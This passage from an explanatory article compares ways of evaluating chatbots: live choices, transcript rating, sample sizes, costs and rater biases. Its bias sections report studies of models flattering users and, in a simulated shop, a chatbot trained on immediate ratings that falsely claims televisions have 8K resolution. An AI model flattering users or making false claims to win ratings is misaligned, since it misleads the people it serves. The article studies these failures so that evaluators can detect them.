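| Final score | 58–65% | 60–66% | 70–73% |
| Log comparison | 77–85% | 56–61% | 54–70% |
| Self-chat comparison | 73–83% | 55–57% | 61–66% |

Live choice separated the fine-tuned model from the untuned one most clearly. Whole-conversation methods were better at separating the models that differed in size, with final scores slightly ahead. Side-by-side methods were far better at separating the models that differed in reply length.

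However, the live-choice figures depend on how the choices are counted. Smith and colleagues ignored the first turn and gave each conversation to the model that won most of the remaining five. This rule enlarges a lead. A model with an 80% chance of winning each turn, independently of the other turns, wins the majority of five turns 94% of the time. When every choice at every turn counts once, live choice gives 71–81% on the fine-tuning pair, 63–68% on the length pair and 48–51% on the size pair.

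Both counts are valid. The winner-takes-all count matches log comparison more closely, since an observer who compares two conversations also weighs many turns before giving one verdict. But the researchers chose it after seeing the results, because it gave the largest separation. On the plain count, live choice still beats log comparison on the fine-tuning pair but falls well behind it on the length pair.

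Smith and colleagues offer three hypotheses to explain the pattern. For the fine-tuning pair, a nonsensical reply may be obvious to the person who has just asked a question but easy to miss for someone reading two whole conversations. For the length pair, seeing both models side by side makes the difference in length obvious. For the size pair, the difference may be so subtle that it emerges only over a whole conversation.

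The written reasons fit the first two explanations. Participants who chose the fine-tuned model often used words such as "follows", "responds" and "acknowledges", while those who chose the untuned model tended to mention topics, such as Paris or a robot. On the length pair, participants praised the longer responses as "detailed" and the shorter ones as "simple" or "direct". These reasons come only from live choice, so they can't show what observers missed.

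The comparison is also confounded, because live choice and log comparison differ in both who judges and what they judge. A participant picks between two responses to the same message, while an observer compares two conversations that may be on different topics, such as hiking and softball. Holding the context fixed removes a lot of variation, and that alone could explain live choice's advantage on the fine-tuning pair. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to show observers the same pairs of responses that participants saw, in the same contexts. Most transcript rating for preference pairs works this way, so the experiment left out the format that developers use most.

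Taking part in the conversation may also matter. Participants' final scores for whole conversations separated the fine-tuning pair at 70–73%, compared with 54–70% for observers who compared whole conversations. The evidence is weak because participants gave scores, while observers chose between conversations.

Smith and colleagues also combined the methods, using one live choice for every five self-chat comparisons. The win rates were 73–81% on length, 54–56% on size and 65–69% on fine-tuning. The mixture therefore kept most of the difference that observers detected on the length pair, but gained little from live choice on the fine-tuning pair.

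### Early turns, late turns and the final score

Live choice shows how a lead develops over a conversation. On the preference question, BlenderBot won 70% of first turns and 89% of sixth turns against its untuned opponent. Against the small model, it won only 26% of first turns, apparently because it began with "Hi" or "Hello" less often. With a fixed opening like this one, a sixth of the choices were mostly about greetings. But when a person opens by asking an assistant for help, the first response is already worth judging.

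The final scores seemed to depend more on the end of the conversation. Smith and colleagues used a regression to predict each participant's final score from their marks at each turn. Marks from later turns generally had larger coefficients, which suggests a recency effect, where people give more weight to what they experienced last. Earlier psychological research found this effect to be stronger when people judge without delay, as participants do here.

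Besides memory, another possible cause is that late responses reveal more about the model than early ones, since repetition and contradictions can only appear once a conversation has some history. Either way, a team that uses final scores should keep conversations equally long for all models. If participants can stop when they like, many will stop right after a bad response, and that response may then count for more.

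Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, found signs of the opposite effect, with bad first impressions going together with low overall ratings. Their participants could leave after three turns, and many left after expressing displeasure, so few poor conversations had a chance to improve. Smith and colleagues required everyone to finish all six turns. The two findings are compatible if people remember both the beginning and the end better than the middle.

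### When a stored response hides the fault

Ghandeharioun and colleagues give an example of what observers can miss. A user tells a chatbot "you're weird", and it answers "i'm sorry". This makes sense as a single stored response, but in a real conversation the same chatbot apologised repeatedly, whatever the user wrote.

In one study, participants rated twelve chatbots, half of which had received extra training to recognise emotion and meaning. They talked with a chatbot for at least three turns before rating it on five qualities. They gave 565 ratings in total, with 36 to 56 people rating each chatbot. The extra training improved the ratings by more than chance could easily explain (p = 0.003).

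Observers saw a short context with two responses and could call a tie. Six to eight people judged each batch of 100 pairs. Agreement between judges, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.176 for chatbots trained on film dialogue and 0.120 for those trained on Reddit, and between 27% and 39% of the judgments were ties. The chatbots with extra training won more often than they lost in all six comparisons, but in one case they won 36.9% of the judgments and lost 36.6%.

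So the observers leaned the same way as the participants, but less clearly. Part of the difference arises because the researchers pooled all twelve chatbots to test the participants' ratings but reported the observers' results for each pair of chatbots separately, which left less data for each result. Many of the film dialogues were also only about three lines long, so observers had little text to judge.

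Observers in the test saw only single responses, so it doesn't show that observers can't judge whole conversations. ACUTE-Eval has observers read whole conversations, where the repeated apology would be hard to overlook.

### How long the work takes

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) reports how long people took to hold conversations and to judge them. Students held 400 conversations with four chatbots, each about 30 messages long, counting both sides. Professional annotators then judged these conversations in several ways. The table gives the median time for each task and its cost at $20 an hour, roughly what the annotators earned.

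| Task | Minutes | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one conversation | 8.08 | $2.69 |
| Rate one whole conversation on eight qualities | 2.81 | $0.94 |
| Compare two whole conversations on eight qualities | 4.35 | $1.45 |
| Label every response for specific faults and strengths | 15.17 | $5.06 |
| Score every response on eight qualities | 19.94 | $6.65 |

An observer can rate an existing conversation in about a third of the time it took to hold it. If the team first has to pay someone to hold the conversation, transcript rating takes almost 11 minutes in total, whereas the participant could have rated the same conversation at the end with a minute or two of extra work. Transcript rating therefore saves time mainly for teams that already have stored conversations or want several opinions on each one.

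Scoring every response took about seven times as long as rating the conversation once, because annotators scored the eight qualities in eight separate passes of about 2.5 minutes each. A team that only wants the overall quality of each response could score it in a single pass, which would take about as long as rating a whole conversation on all eight qualities.

Scoring every response may be worth the effort. Finch and colleagues tested how many of the six possible pairs of chatbots each method could tell apart at the 5% level, using 32 conversations per chatbot, or 32 comparisons per pair. Scoring the quality of every response separated four pairs, while giving each conversation a single quality score separated only one, as did comparing whole conversations. Part of this advantage may not be real if the statistical test counted every response as independent evidence.

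Specific labels did best. Counting the responses in which a chatbot contradicted itself distinguished five of the six pairs of chatbots, and counting false or invented facts distinguished all six. These labels were also better than observers' scores for comparable qualities at predicting how participants had rated their own conversations. Signs that the chatbot had misunderstood the user's emotions, ignored what the user wrote or lacked common sense were especially informative. The amount of knowledge the chatbot displayed predicted little, at least in small talk.

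In this test, comparing two conversations side by side was less sensitive than scoring them one at a time, but on Smith and colleagues' length pair it was far more sensitive. The small sample may be one reason, since a test with 32 comparisons can reliably detect only a win rate of about 74% or more. The conversations were also more than twice as long, and observers had to remember two of them while answering eight questions.

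An even faster method is to let chatbots talk to each other. In *Spot The Bot* (Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues, 2020), observers read conversations between chatbots, mixed with conversations between people, and marked each speaker as human, bot or unsure. The chatbot that observers more often marked as human won. Each judgment took 18 to 26 seconds, while three researchers who talked with the chatbots themselves needed 136 to 238 seconds per conversation.

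Deriu and colleagues found that about 40 conversations per pair of chatbots usually gave a stable ranking. They estimated 16 minutes of work per pair, assuming one judgment per conversation. In their experiment, they cut each conversation to three different lengths and had two people judge each version. Those six judgments per conversation would bring the estimate to about 96 minutes per pair.

But the ranking missed how well Hugging Face's chatbot did with people. The chatbot was one of the top two in a competition where people talked with the entrants, yet it ranked below that competition's baseline. In Li and colleagues' test, a Hugging Face chatbot also did much worse in self-chats than with people. Passing for human is also a poor goal for an assistant, since most developers want their assistants to be open about being an AI.

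### Using stored conversations more than once

A live choice applies only to one conversation with one pair of models, so evaluating a new model requires new conversations. Observers can reuse stored conversations in many comparisons. With N conversations from each of two models, a team can form up to N² different pairs, so 20 conversations per model are enough for 400 comparisons. Smith and colleagues let observers judge each pairing at most once.

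The 400 comparisons contain much less information than 400 comparisons of fresh conversations. If one participant happens to ask about a topic that model A handles badly, that conversation will lose most of its 20 comparisons. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a handful of conversations may not represent how the models usually perform.

The loss is easy to estimate. Suppose that differences among model A's conversations account for 10% of the variation in observers' choices, and differences among model B's for another 10%. If each conversation appears equally often, n comparisons of N conversations per model are worth about

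1/(0.2/N + 0.8/n)

independent comparisons. With 20 conversations per model, even an unlimited number of comparisons would be worth only 100. (The 10% is an assumption. A team can estimate its own figure from a pilot in which several observers judge the same conversations.)

The next table shows three ways to use this freedom. On average, holding a six-turn conversation takes 3.9 minutes and comparing two such conversations takes 67 seconds, based on the hours Smith and colleagues report.

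| Conversations per model | Comparisons | Worth this many independent ones | Rater hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, in every possible pairing | 400 | 83 | 10.0 |
| 50, each used three times | 150 | 107 | 9.3 |
| 83, each used once | 83 | 83 | 12.3 |

Using each conversation in a few comparisons gives the most information per hour. Comparing all N² pairings wastes observers' time, while using each conversation only once wastes the time participants spent on it. When a product already has thousands of stored conversations, no extra participant time is needed, so observers should see a fresh pair of conversations every time.

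Stored conversations also save money when a team evaluates a new model. If the team has logs from its last five models, it can compare the new model with all of them after collecting conversations only with the new one. But the old conversations came from a particular group of people at a particular time. If the new participants ask harder questions, the new model will look worse than it is.

Scores are even less stable. Smith and colleagues found that live marks and final scores depended strongly on the day of collection, probably because different people were working, so they ran all four models at the same time. If a model averages 4.2 in March and 4.0 in June, it may not have gotten worse.

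### How many judgments a comparison needs

Suppose a team wants to be fairly sure of noticing that people prefer model A 60% of the time. The usual standard is a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a true win rate of p, the number of independent judgments is

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 - p)))²/(p - 0.5)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For p = 0.6, the numerator is 1.94 and the denominator is 0.01, which gives 194 judgments.

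| True win rate | Independent judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

Detecting a five-point lead takes four times as much data as detecting a ten-point lead. For scores on a five-point scale, Finch and colleagues report that 100 conversations per model give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.4 points if the standard deviation is 1.

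Choices from the same live conversation aren't independent, so the team has to multiply the 194 choices by the design effect, which is the divisor used earlier for unrolled conversations. With six turns per conversation and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the design effect is again 2, so the team needs 388 choices, or 65 conversations.

The next table converts these numbers into hours, using 9 minutes for a live-choice conversation and the same times as before for the other tasks. It assumes one conversation per participant and only a few comparisons per observer, so that no one person's taste dominates the results.

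| Collection | Work | Rater hours |
|---|---|---|
| Live choice | 65 conversations | 9.8 |
| Log comparison, logs already exist | 194 comparisons | 3.6 |
| Log comparison, people hold new conversations, each used three times | 182 conversations, 273 comparisons | 16.9 |
| Log comparison, people hold new conversations, each used once | 388 conversations, 194 comparisons | 28.8 |

At the same win rate, live choice takes almost three times as long as reading existing logs, but clearly less time than collecting new logs and reading them.

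The correlation of 0.2 may be too high. Smith and colleagues split their live choices into blocks of 45 minutes of work and found that the win rate varied between blocks with a standard deviation of 8 to 11 points. A block contained about 25 choices after leaving out first turns, and with 25 independent choices the win rate would vary by 8 to 10 points by chance alone. This suggests a design effect closer to 1.2, which would reduce the 65 conversations to 39. The check is crude, because each pair and question had only about eight blocks, and each person could hold only one conversation for each. If 20 regulars held most of the conversations, the design effect would be much larger.

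Smith and colleagues made the common mistake of ignoring the correlation when they estimated the time needed for a significant result. They used a binomial test on individual turns, which treats each choice as independent, so their estimates for live choice are probably too low, though perhaps not by much.

The larger problem is the assumption that both methods would produce the same 60% win rate. In practice, one method may show a large lead where another shows almost none. The table below applies the same calculation to the average win rates from Smith and colleagues' three pairs and counts every live choice once. The hours for log comparison include only reading.

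| Pair | Live choice: win rate | Live choice: hours | Log comparison: win rate | Log comparison: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 77% | 1.4 | 61% | 3.0 |
| Length | 65% | 4.4 | 80% | 0.4 |
| Size | 49% | No lead to detect | 59% | 4.5 |

On the fine-tuning pair, live choice takes less than half as many hours as log comparison, even though each judgment takes longer. On the length pair, log comparison takes about one-eleventh of the hours live choice does, provided the logs already exist. The win rates come from small samples, so the hours are imprecise, but the differences between the rows are larger than any saving a team could make by getting people to read faster.

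A pilot is the best way to find out which row a new pair of models resembles. Twenty live conversations and fifty log comparisons take about four hours in total. That is too little data to pick the better of two similar models, but it would show whether one method detects a large lead and the other detects none. The team should then collect fresh data for the final test, because choosing the method that gave its favourite the larger lead and also counting the pilot data would overstate that lead.

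### Costs beyond rater time

At $20 an hour, the 65 live conversations cost less than $200 in wages. Most of the expense of comparing two models lies elsewhere.

Live collection needs working models whenever participants are online. Smith and colleagues collected data on weekdays during US working hours over several weeks, and a server costs money even while it waits for the next participant. For transcript rating, a team can generate all responses in one run and then switch the model off. Lambert mentions the work of keeping models available as one reason some teams treat writing prompts and comparing responses as separate jobs.

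Slow models also make live chat more expensive, because participants are paid while they wait. If each response takes 30 seconds longer, a six-turn live-choice conversation takes 12 minutes instead of 9. Finch and colleagues accepted only chatbots that replied within 10 seconds, so they tested one of their four without its internet search, which made it too slow. Current models may reason or use tools for several minutes, so a live test with a strict time limit could measure a weaker version of the product. Observers can judge transcripts from the slow version without waiting for each response.

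Recruiting cheaper raters can fail, which cancels the savings from their lower pay. Finch and colleagues offered the same five conversations to students, Mechanical Turk workers and professional annotators for labelling. After two weeks, only the professionals had finished, because too few students took part and too few Mechanical Turk workers passed the training. The professionals earned about twice as much per hour.

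Writing instructions also takes work, and the same researchers ran four rounds of pilots before their main study. In the first, annotators had to keep up to nine labels in mind, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.18. Among annotators with a graduate education, alpha rose from 0.39 to 0.50 after the team split the work into smaller tasks. The researchers also read all 400 conversations to check for personal information before publishing them. Even at two minutes each, that would take more than 13 hours, longer than the live collection in the example above.

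According to Deriu and colleagues, the organisers of the competition in which Hugging Face's chatbot did well discarded half of the conversations people had held because their quality was too low. Discarding half doubles the price of each usable conversation. Discarding a comparison of stored conversations costs less, because another observer can judge the same pair again.

Collecting training data costs far more than comparing two models. Lambert says a six-week vendor contract like the one described earlier costs about $500,000, and counts it among the smaller ones. Vendors often discount the first batches to attract customers. But if a buyer discards the first two of six equal batches, each usable judgment costs 50% more than the contract's average price per judgment.

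A delay on the buyer's side can be just as expensive, because vendors book their workforce far ahead and a team whose model isn't ready can't easily move the start date. Lambert adds that companies have probably spent millions of dollars on human data that never reached a final model. Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action, so a team on a tight schedule should leave time for disputes.

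## How the judgments of participants and observers are biased

Collecting more judgments makes a comparison more precise, but it doesn't correct a bias that most raters share. If six out of ten raters prefer flattery to a correction, a thousand judgments will only give a more exact measure of that preference, and training on them will probably produce a model that flatters.

Some biases mainly affect participants, whose own beliefs and feelings are at stake. Others mainly affect observers, or affect both groups.

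| Source of bias | Participants | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| The response approves of the rater's views or conduct | Yes, because the conversation is often about them | Probably less, unless they share the view or imagine being the user |
| The rater doesn't know what the user meant | Rarely | Often |
| One overall impression colours every rating | Probably | Probably |
| Length, formatting and a confident tone pass for quality | Yes | Yes |
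| The rater can't tell whether a statement is true | Often, since they asked because they didn't know | Yes, unless they have the knowledge or time to check |
| The rating comes before the consequences | Usually | Usually |

### When the response is about the rater

People who ask for advice about a quarrel often hope to hear that they were right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people to see how such responses affect the recipients. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe two experiments in detail.

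In one experiment, 804 people read a story from a Reddit forum where posters ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had disagreed. People imagined being the poster, then read either GPT-4o's approving response or a rewritten version that sided with the forum. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat each person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

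| Effect of approving responses, compared with disapproving ones | Imagined conflict | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the responses | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Willingness to use the model again | 13% higher | 13% higher |
| Belief that they had been right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |

People rated approving responses higher even when they only imagined being in someone else's conflict. This matters for transcript rating because instructions often ask observers to put themselves in the user's place, which may help them understand the request but may also make them enjoy the flattery. Neither experiment included raters who stayed detached, so it is unclear whether detachment would have removed the effect. The two 9% figures also come from different conflicts and conversations of different lengths,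 so the match may be partly coincidence.

The choice in the live experiment was probably starker than the one raters normally face. The disapproving model had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which few developers would want. Some people may have marked it down for being harsh and might have liked a model that disagreed more gently. Nobody had established who was at fault in these conflicts, so the approving model was presumably right some of the time.

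Asking participants whether a response was fair wouldn't solve the problem, because in their written comments they described approving models as objective about as often as disapproving ones.

### How often preferred responses agree with the user

These experiments show that people can reward flattery, but not how much of that reward ends up in the data that developers train on. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by researchers at Meta, measured this in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Community Alignment is the dataset of 3,603 people in five countries from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

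The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those where the user had made a claim. A language model graded how agreeable each response was, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. It also judged whether the claim was valid, because agreeing with a correct claim isn't sycophancy.

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin |
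|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

The margin is the share of pairs where the preferred response was more agreeable minus the share where it was less agreeable. Excluding ties, the preferred response was more agreeable in 59% of pairs in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and in 52% in Community Alignment. HH-RLHF's larger margin therefore comes from fewer ties, rather than from raters favouring agreement more strongly.

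Raters prefer the more agreeable response by small margins overall, and the pattern is mixed across different kinds of claim. If human feedback simply taught models to flatter, the margins should be wide, including when the user is wrong.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
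| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | -2.3 |

Developers would want some of the preference for agreement, since raters should prefer a response that confirms a correct claim to one that disputes it. The researchers also checked directly for inappropriate agreement. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred response alone agreed inappropriately in 10.9% of pairs, and the rejected response alone did so in 8.8%. The difference was similarly small in HH-RLHF and almost zero in Community Alignment.

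However, the largest margin in the table is +23.4 points, for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena. Voters do seem to reward the response that takes the user's side, at least for this kind of question. The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers report only that each group contains more than 100 comparisons. With 100 comparisons, half of them ties, the margin of error would be about 13 points.

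The user's attitude may also matter. When Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim but seemed open to disagreement, the margin was -3.5 points, so the preferred response was slightly more often the less agreeable one.

Small margins can still cause problems in training. A reward model trained on many correct claims may learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with false claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train models on the human preferences to test it. A signal that is harmless at a low weight can also become harmful when a developer increases that weight, as OpenAI suspects happened with thumbs ratings in the GPT-4o update.

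The measurements rely on a language model to judge agreement. Three graders often disagreed about which response in a pair was more agreeable, with kappas between 0.29 and 0.41. But all three found a positive overall margin in each dataset, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on the choice of grader.

The study can't show how live judging affects sycophancy, because none of the datasets consists of observers' judgments of other people's conversations. People in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena judged responses to their own messages, and those in Community Alignment judged responses to set prompts before writing their own. The datasets also differ in other ways:

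- **Topics.** About 37% of the Community Alignment examples involve the user's self-image, compared with about 10% in Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena has more false claims than HH-RLHF, and more users who seem unwilling to hear disagreement.
- **Models.** Chatbot Arena usually compares two different models, so a vote for the more agreeable response may really be a vote for the more capable model. HH-RLHF compares early versions of Anthropic's models.
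- **Raters.** Chatbot Arena's voters chose to visit the site, while HH-RLHF's raters were paid US workers and Community Alignment's came from five countries.

Language doesn't seem to explain Community Alignment's small margin, since the margin was only +0.7 points for the English examples. Its instruction to judge by one's own values might explain it, but testing that would require giving similar people different instructions for the same responses.

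### Guessing what the user wanted

*How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few papers that directly compare participants and observers. Participants talked with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 for about ten turns, either about an emotional experience or a topic such as the piano. They then rated the conversation from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including how much they liked it. For 96 of the conversations, three observers answered the same questions as if they had been the user.

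A correlation of 1 between the two sets of ratings would mean that observers ranked the conversations exactly as participants did, and 0 would mean no relation. For liking, the correlation was 0.14 in the emotional conversations and 0.35 in the factual ones. With about 50 conversations of each kind, the true values could plausibly be anywhere from -0.14 to 0.40 for the emotional conversations and from 0.07 to 0.58 for the factual ones. A lower correlation in the emotional conversations would make sense, since an observer can recognise a clear explanation of the piano more easily than a response that comforted someone else.

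Observers also disagreed with each other, which limits how well their average can match anything. Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.25 for every quality. If it was 0.25, the average of three observers would have a reliability of

3 × 0.25/(1 + 2 × 0.25) = 0.5

Even if a participant rated without any error, the highest correlation to expect would then be √0.5, or about 0.71. Correcting for this raises the two correlations to about 0.20 and 0.49. Observers may understand users somewhat better than these corrected figures indicate, because participants' ratings also contain errors and some alphas may have been well below 0.25.

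In one conversation, a participant wrote about preparing their taxes in a fairly formal tone, and the chatbot replied casually, with phrases such as "Ah, taxes!" The participant later became more casual. Observers rated the two styles as similar (4, 4 and 5), but the participant gave a 2. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the participant noticed having to adapt to the chatbot, while the observers saw only that the styles ended up alike.

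In the factual conversations, participants' liking correlated more strongly with observers' ratings of consistency (0.47) than with observers' guesses about that liking (0.35). The difference could be chance, and it didn't hold clearly in the emotional conversations. Still, it supports asking observers about things they can see in the text, such as contradictions, rather than about how the user felt.

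Observers who have to guess how satisfied a user was may disagree about which of two conversations went better. Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026), in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, call this kind of rating an "observer judgment of presumed satisfaction". They compared assistants that helped simulated users book hotels and restaurants. On 175 pairs of conversations, human raters agreed with each other 47.4% of the time when they could also call a tie (kappa 0.189). Language-model judges predicted higher user satisfaction with assistants that adapted to the user's personality, although these assistants made more unsupported claims.

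A team can reduce observers' guesswork by telling them what the user had in mind. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a pilot in which nine people read stored conversations along with a note explaining what the user had meant but not written. In live chats, participants could write such a note themselves before seeing any response. If they wrote it afterwards, they might adjust it to fit the response they liked.

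### When one impression colours every rating

Many rating forms ask about several qualities, such as accuracy, trust and friendliness. If the halo effect is strong, the additional ratings provide little extra information.

Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues tested this in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), using 200 stored conversations in which one person recommended films to another. They recruited 124 observers, removed seven who failed quality checks, and analysed 1,053 annotations, each covering 18 qualities. Four to eight observers rated each conversation from the point of view of the person seeking a film.

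The researchers estimated how much of the variation in ratings came from differences between conversations, rather than from strict or lenient raters and random error. If a single rating has a reliability of R, the average of k ratings has a reliability of

kR/(1 + (k - 1)R)

They used about 5.14 raters on average. The last column applies the same formula to find how many raters would be needed to reach a reliability of 0.75, the usual threshold for good reliability.

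| Quality | One rater | About five raters | Raters needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of recommendations | 0.30 | 0.69 | 7 |
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 | 7 |
| Explainability | 0.19 | 0.55 | 13 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 | 17 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 | 22 |

Five observers are almost enough to rate satisfaction reliably, but far too few for rapport. However, reliability only shows that observers roughly agree with each other. Müller and colleagues had no ratings from the participants in the conversations, so even seven observers who agree about satisfaction could be wrong about how satisfied the film seeker was.

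The paper also gives a stricter measure of reliability, which is zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. The researchers attribute this to some raters scoring more harshly than others. But Krippendorff's alpha also counts such differences as disagreement, and it reached 0.28, so the zeros may come from a fault in the statistical fit.

Thirteen of the 18 qualities fell into three closely related groups. The first included satisfaction, trust, willingness to use the system again and willingness to buy. The second included control, adaptability and attentiveness. The third and largest included accuracy, response quality, understanding, ease of use, usefulness and transparency. Müller and colleagues interpret this as a strong halo effect.

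The halo effect is a plausible explanation, but good recommenders may simply be good at many things. To tell the two explanations apart, a team could replace a correct fact in a conversation with a false one and leave everything else unchanged. If observers who notice the error also give lower ratings for friendliness, the halo effect is affecting their judgment.

Participants may be as susceptible to the halo effect as observers are. In a study by Numaya and colleagues, participants' liking of a chatbot correlated with their ratings of its empathy at 0.74 and of its engagingness at 0.80. These correlations could arise because liking a chatbot raises its other ratings, or because people like chatbots that are empathetic and engaging.

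For observers, the practical response is to ask about fewer qualities and collect more ratings of each. Müller and colleagues recommend a small core set that includes satisfaction and usefulness. If a team needs separate information on accuracy, it can have different raters check facts and rate only accuracy. Participants can't divide the work this way because each conversation has only one participant.

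### Faults that both kinds of rater miss

A well-formatted answer looks carefully written to both participants and observers. Lambert also mentions prefix bias, where the beginning of a response has too much influence on which response people choose. He considers a preference for long or heavily formatted responses easier to detect and correct in training than sycophancy.

One reason is that software can count words. A team can add length to the Bradley-Terry formula when it trains a reward model:

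P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A - r_B + b(L_A - L_B))

Here L is the length of each response and b is the average effect of length on raters' choices. If b were, for example, 0.3 per 100 words, a response would win 65% of the time against an equally good one that is 200 words shorter. The team then uses only r to guide fine-tuning. Some responses are longer for good reason, and the formula may wrongly attribute part of their advantage to length. Flattery is harder to correct in this way because someone must judge the user's work to decide whether praise is deserved.

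Observers catch more factual errors than participants only if they have the relevant training or paid time to look things up. Otherwise, they too will probably believe an invented reference.

Subtler faults can escape raters even when the form asks about them. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 respond to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post in three ways: with no special instructions, as a close friend, and as a therapist. Both roles made its responses more soothing. But as a friend it agreed more often with the poster's account of who or what was to blame, while as a therapist it more often offered another way to see the situation.

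The researchers then showed 94 American adults one post each, with its three responses in random order. Average helpfulness, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 2.73 for the default response, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist, with no reliable difference. These raters also looked for signs of endorsement, such as agreement with the poster's moral judgment of someone else. They found 18 (60%) of the 30 cases that two clinically trained raters had both identified. Where both trained raters saw no endorsement, the lay raters agreed 86% of the time.

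Despite the paper's title, these raters were observers reading strangers' posts. The results show that ordinary observers can overlook endorsement and find responses about equally helpful whether they contain more or less of it. Because the posters gave no ratings, the results can't establish whether users prefer endorsement, although experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that many would.

The results also don't show whether endorsement does harm, because Chi and colleagues didn't measure how anyone felt afterwards. Someone whose landlord has cheated them may deserve agreement. The trained raters agreed only moderately about endorsement (kappa 0.40). The differences between the roles were modest, at about a third of a standard deviation between friend and therapist, so similar helpfulness ratings aren't very surprising.

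For advice on personal problems, a team could ask participants whether the response helped and trained observers whether it endorsed a doubtful account of events. Language models could do some of the observers' work. In this study, agreement with the trained raters' average on endorsement was higher for two language models (kappas of 0.63 and 0.65) than for the lay raters' average (0.41).

### Ratings before and after the outcome

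Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that ratings given too early can reward a model for raising false hopes. For example, a user who asks which television to buy and rates the advice immediately has to rely on what they expect to happen, and the model's words can change that expectation. If they wait until the television arrives, they can base the rating on what did happen.

The researchers tested this with a simulated shop. In each conversation, the chatbot could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. The customer then bought one or left. The true value of the purchase was

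- 0 if the customer bought nothing,
- -1 if the product lacked a feature the customer needed,
- the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, if the product was suitable.

For example, if the cheapest suitable television costs $1,000 and the customer pays $1,250 for another suitable one, the value is 0.8.

A large language model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations. When it judged them immediately, training raised the customer's satisfaction but lowered the average true value of the purchases to below zero. In one case, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when neither did. When the model learned what the customer had bought and whether it met their needs before judging, satisfaction and true value both rose.

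This shows how early ratings can mislead training, but not how often they do so with real users. The training feedback came from a simulated customer who had no way to check a claim before buying, and the chatbots were small models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers also report a user study in which people got better outcomes and were more satisfied with the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback.

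Participants and observers usually both judge before the outcome is known, but a team can give either group more information. The team can ask users a week later whether the repair worked, although those who answer may not be typical. Observers can judge suggested code after software has run it, or read the later part of a conversation where the user reports what happened. Liang and colleagues propose simulating the outcome when it isn't available. The simulation shouldn't rely on the chatbot's claims, because a false claim about 8K resolution could then lead to a simulated outcome that is better than the real one would be.

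Waiting to rate a conversation probably doesn't help much unless the rater learns something in the meantime. When support agents at Airbnb judged suggested replies after a case instead of during it, their preferences barely changed. Waiting may reduce the extra influence of the last few turns, but the rater may also forget details.

Outcomes can also mislead. A user may follow good advice about a job interview and not get the job, or follow bad advice and get it by luck. Much of this luck averages out over many cases, but a single bad outcome is weak evidence against a response. For questions about values or taste, there may be no outcome that shows which response was better.

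### Having someone else judge the responses

If participants reward flattery because it is about them, an obvious remedy is to have someone else choose between the responses. Lambert discusses this as an open question and credits John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with inspiring it.

Suppose a user shares a business plan and asks for an opinion. One response praises the idea, and the other points out that the plan leaves out rent. The user has spent months on the plan and may choose the praise. An observer who hasn't worked on it can more easily appreciate the warning. The observer also has less reason to reward the chatbot for agreeing with earlier messages, because the user wrote them.

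Having an observer rate the transcript doesn't correct for beliefs that the observer and the user share. If both think a popular diet cures diabetes, both may prefer the response that confirms it. Observers can also bring new biases, for example by choosing the response that criticises the user's politics because they dislike those politics. And if the instructions tell observers to imagine being the user, they may respond to praise much as the user would, as people did in the imagined conflicts.

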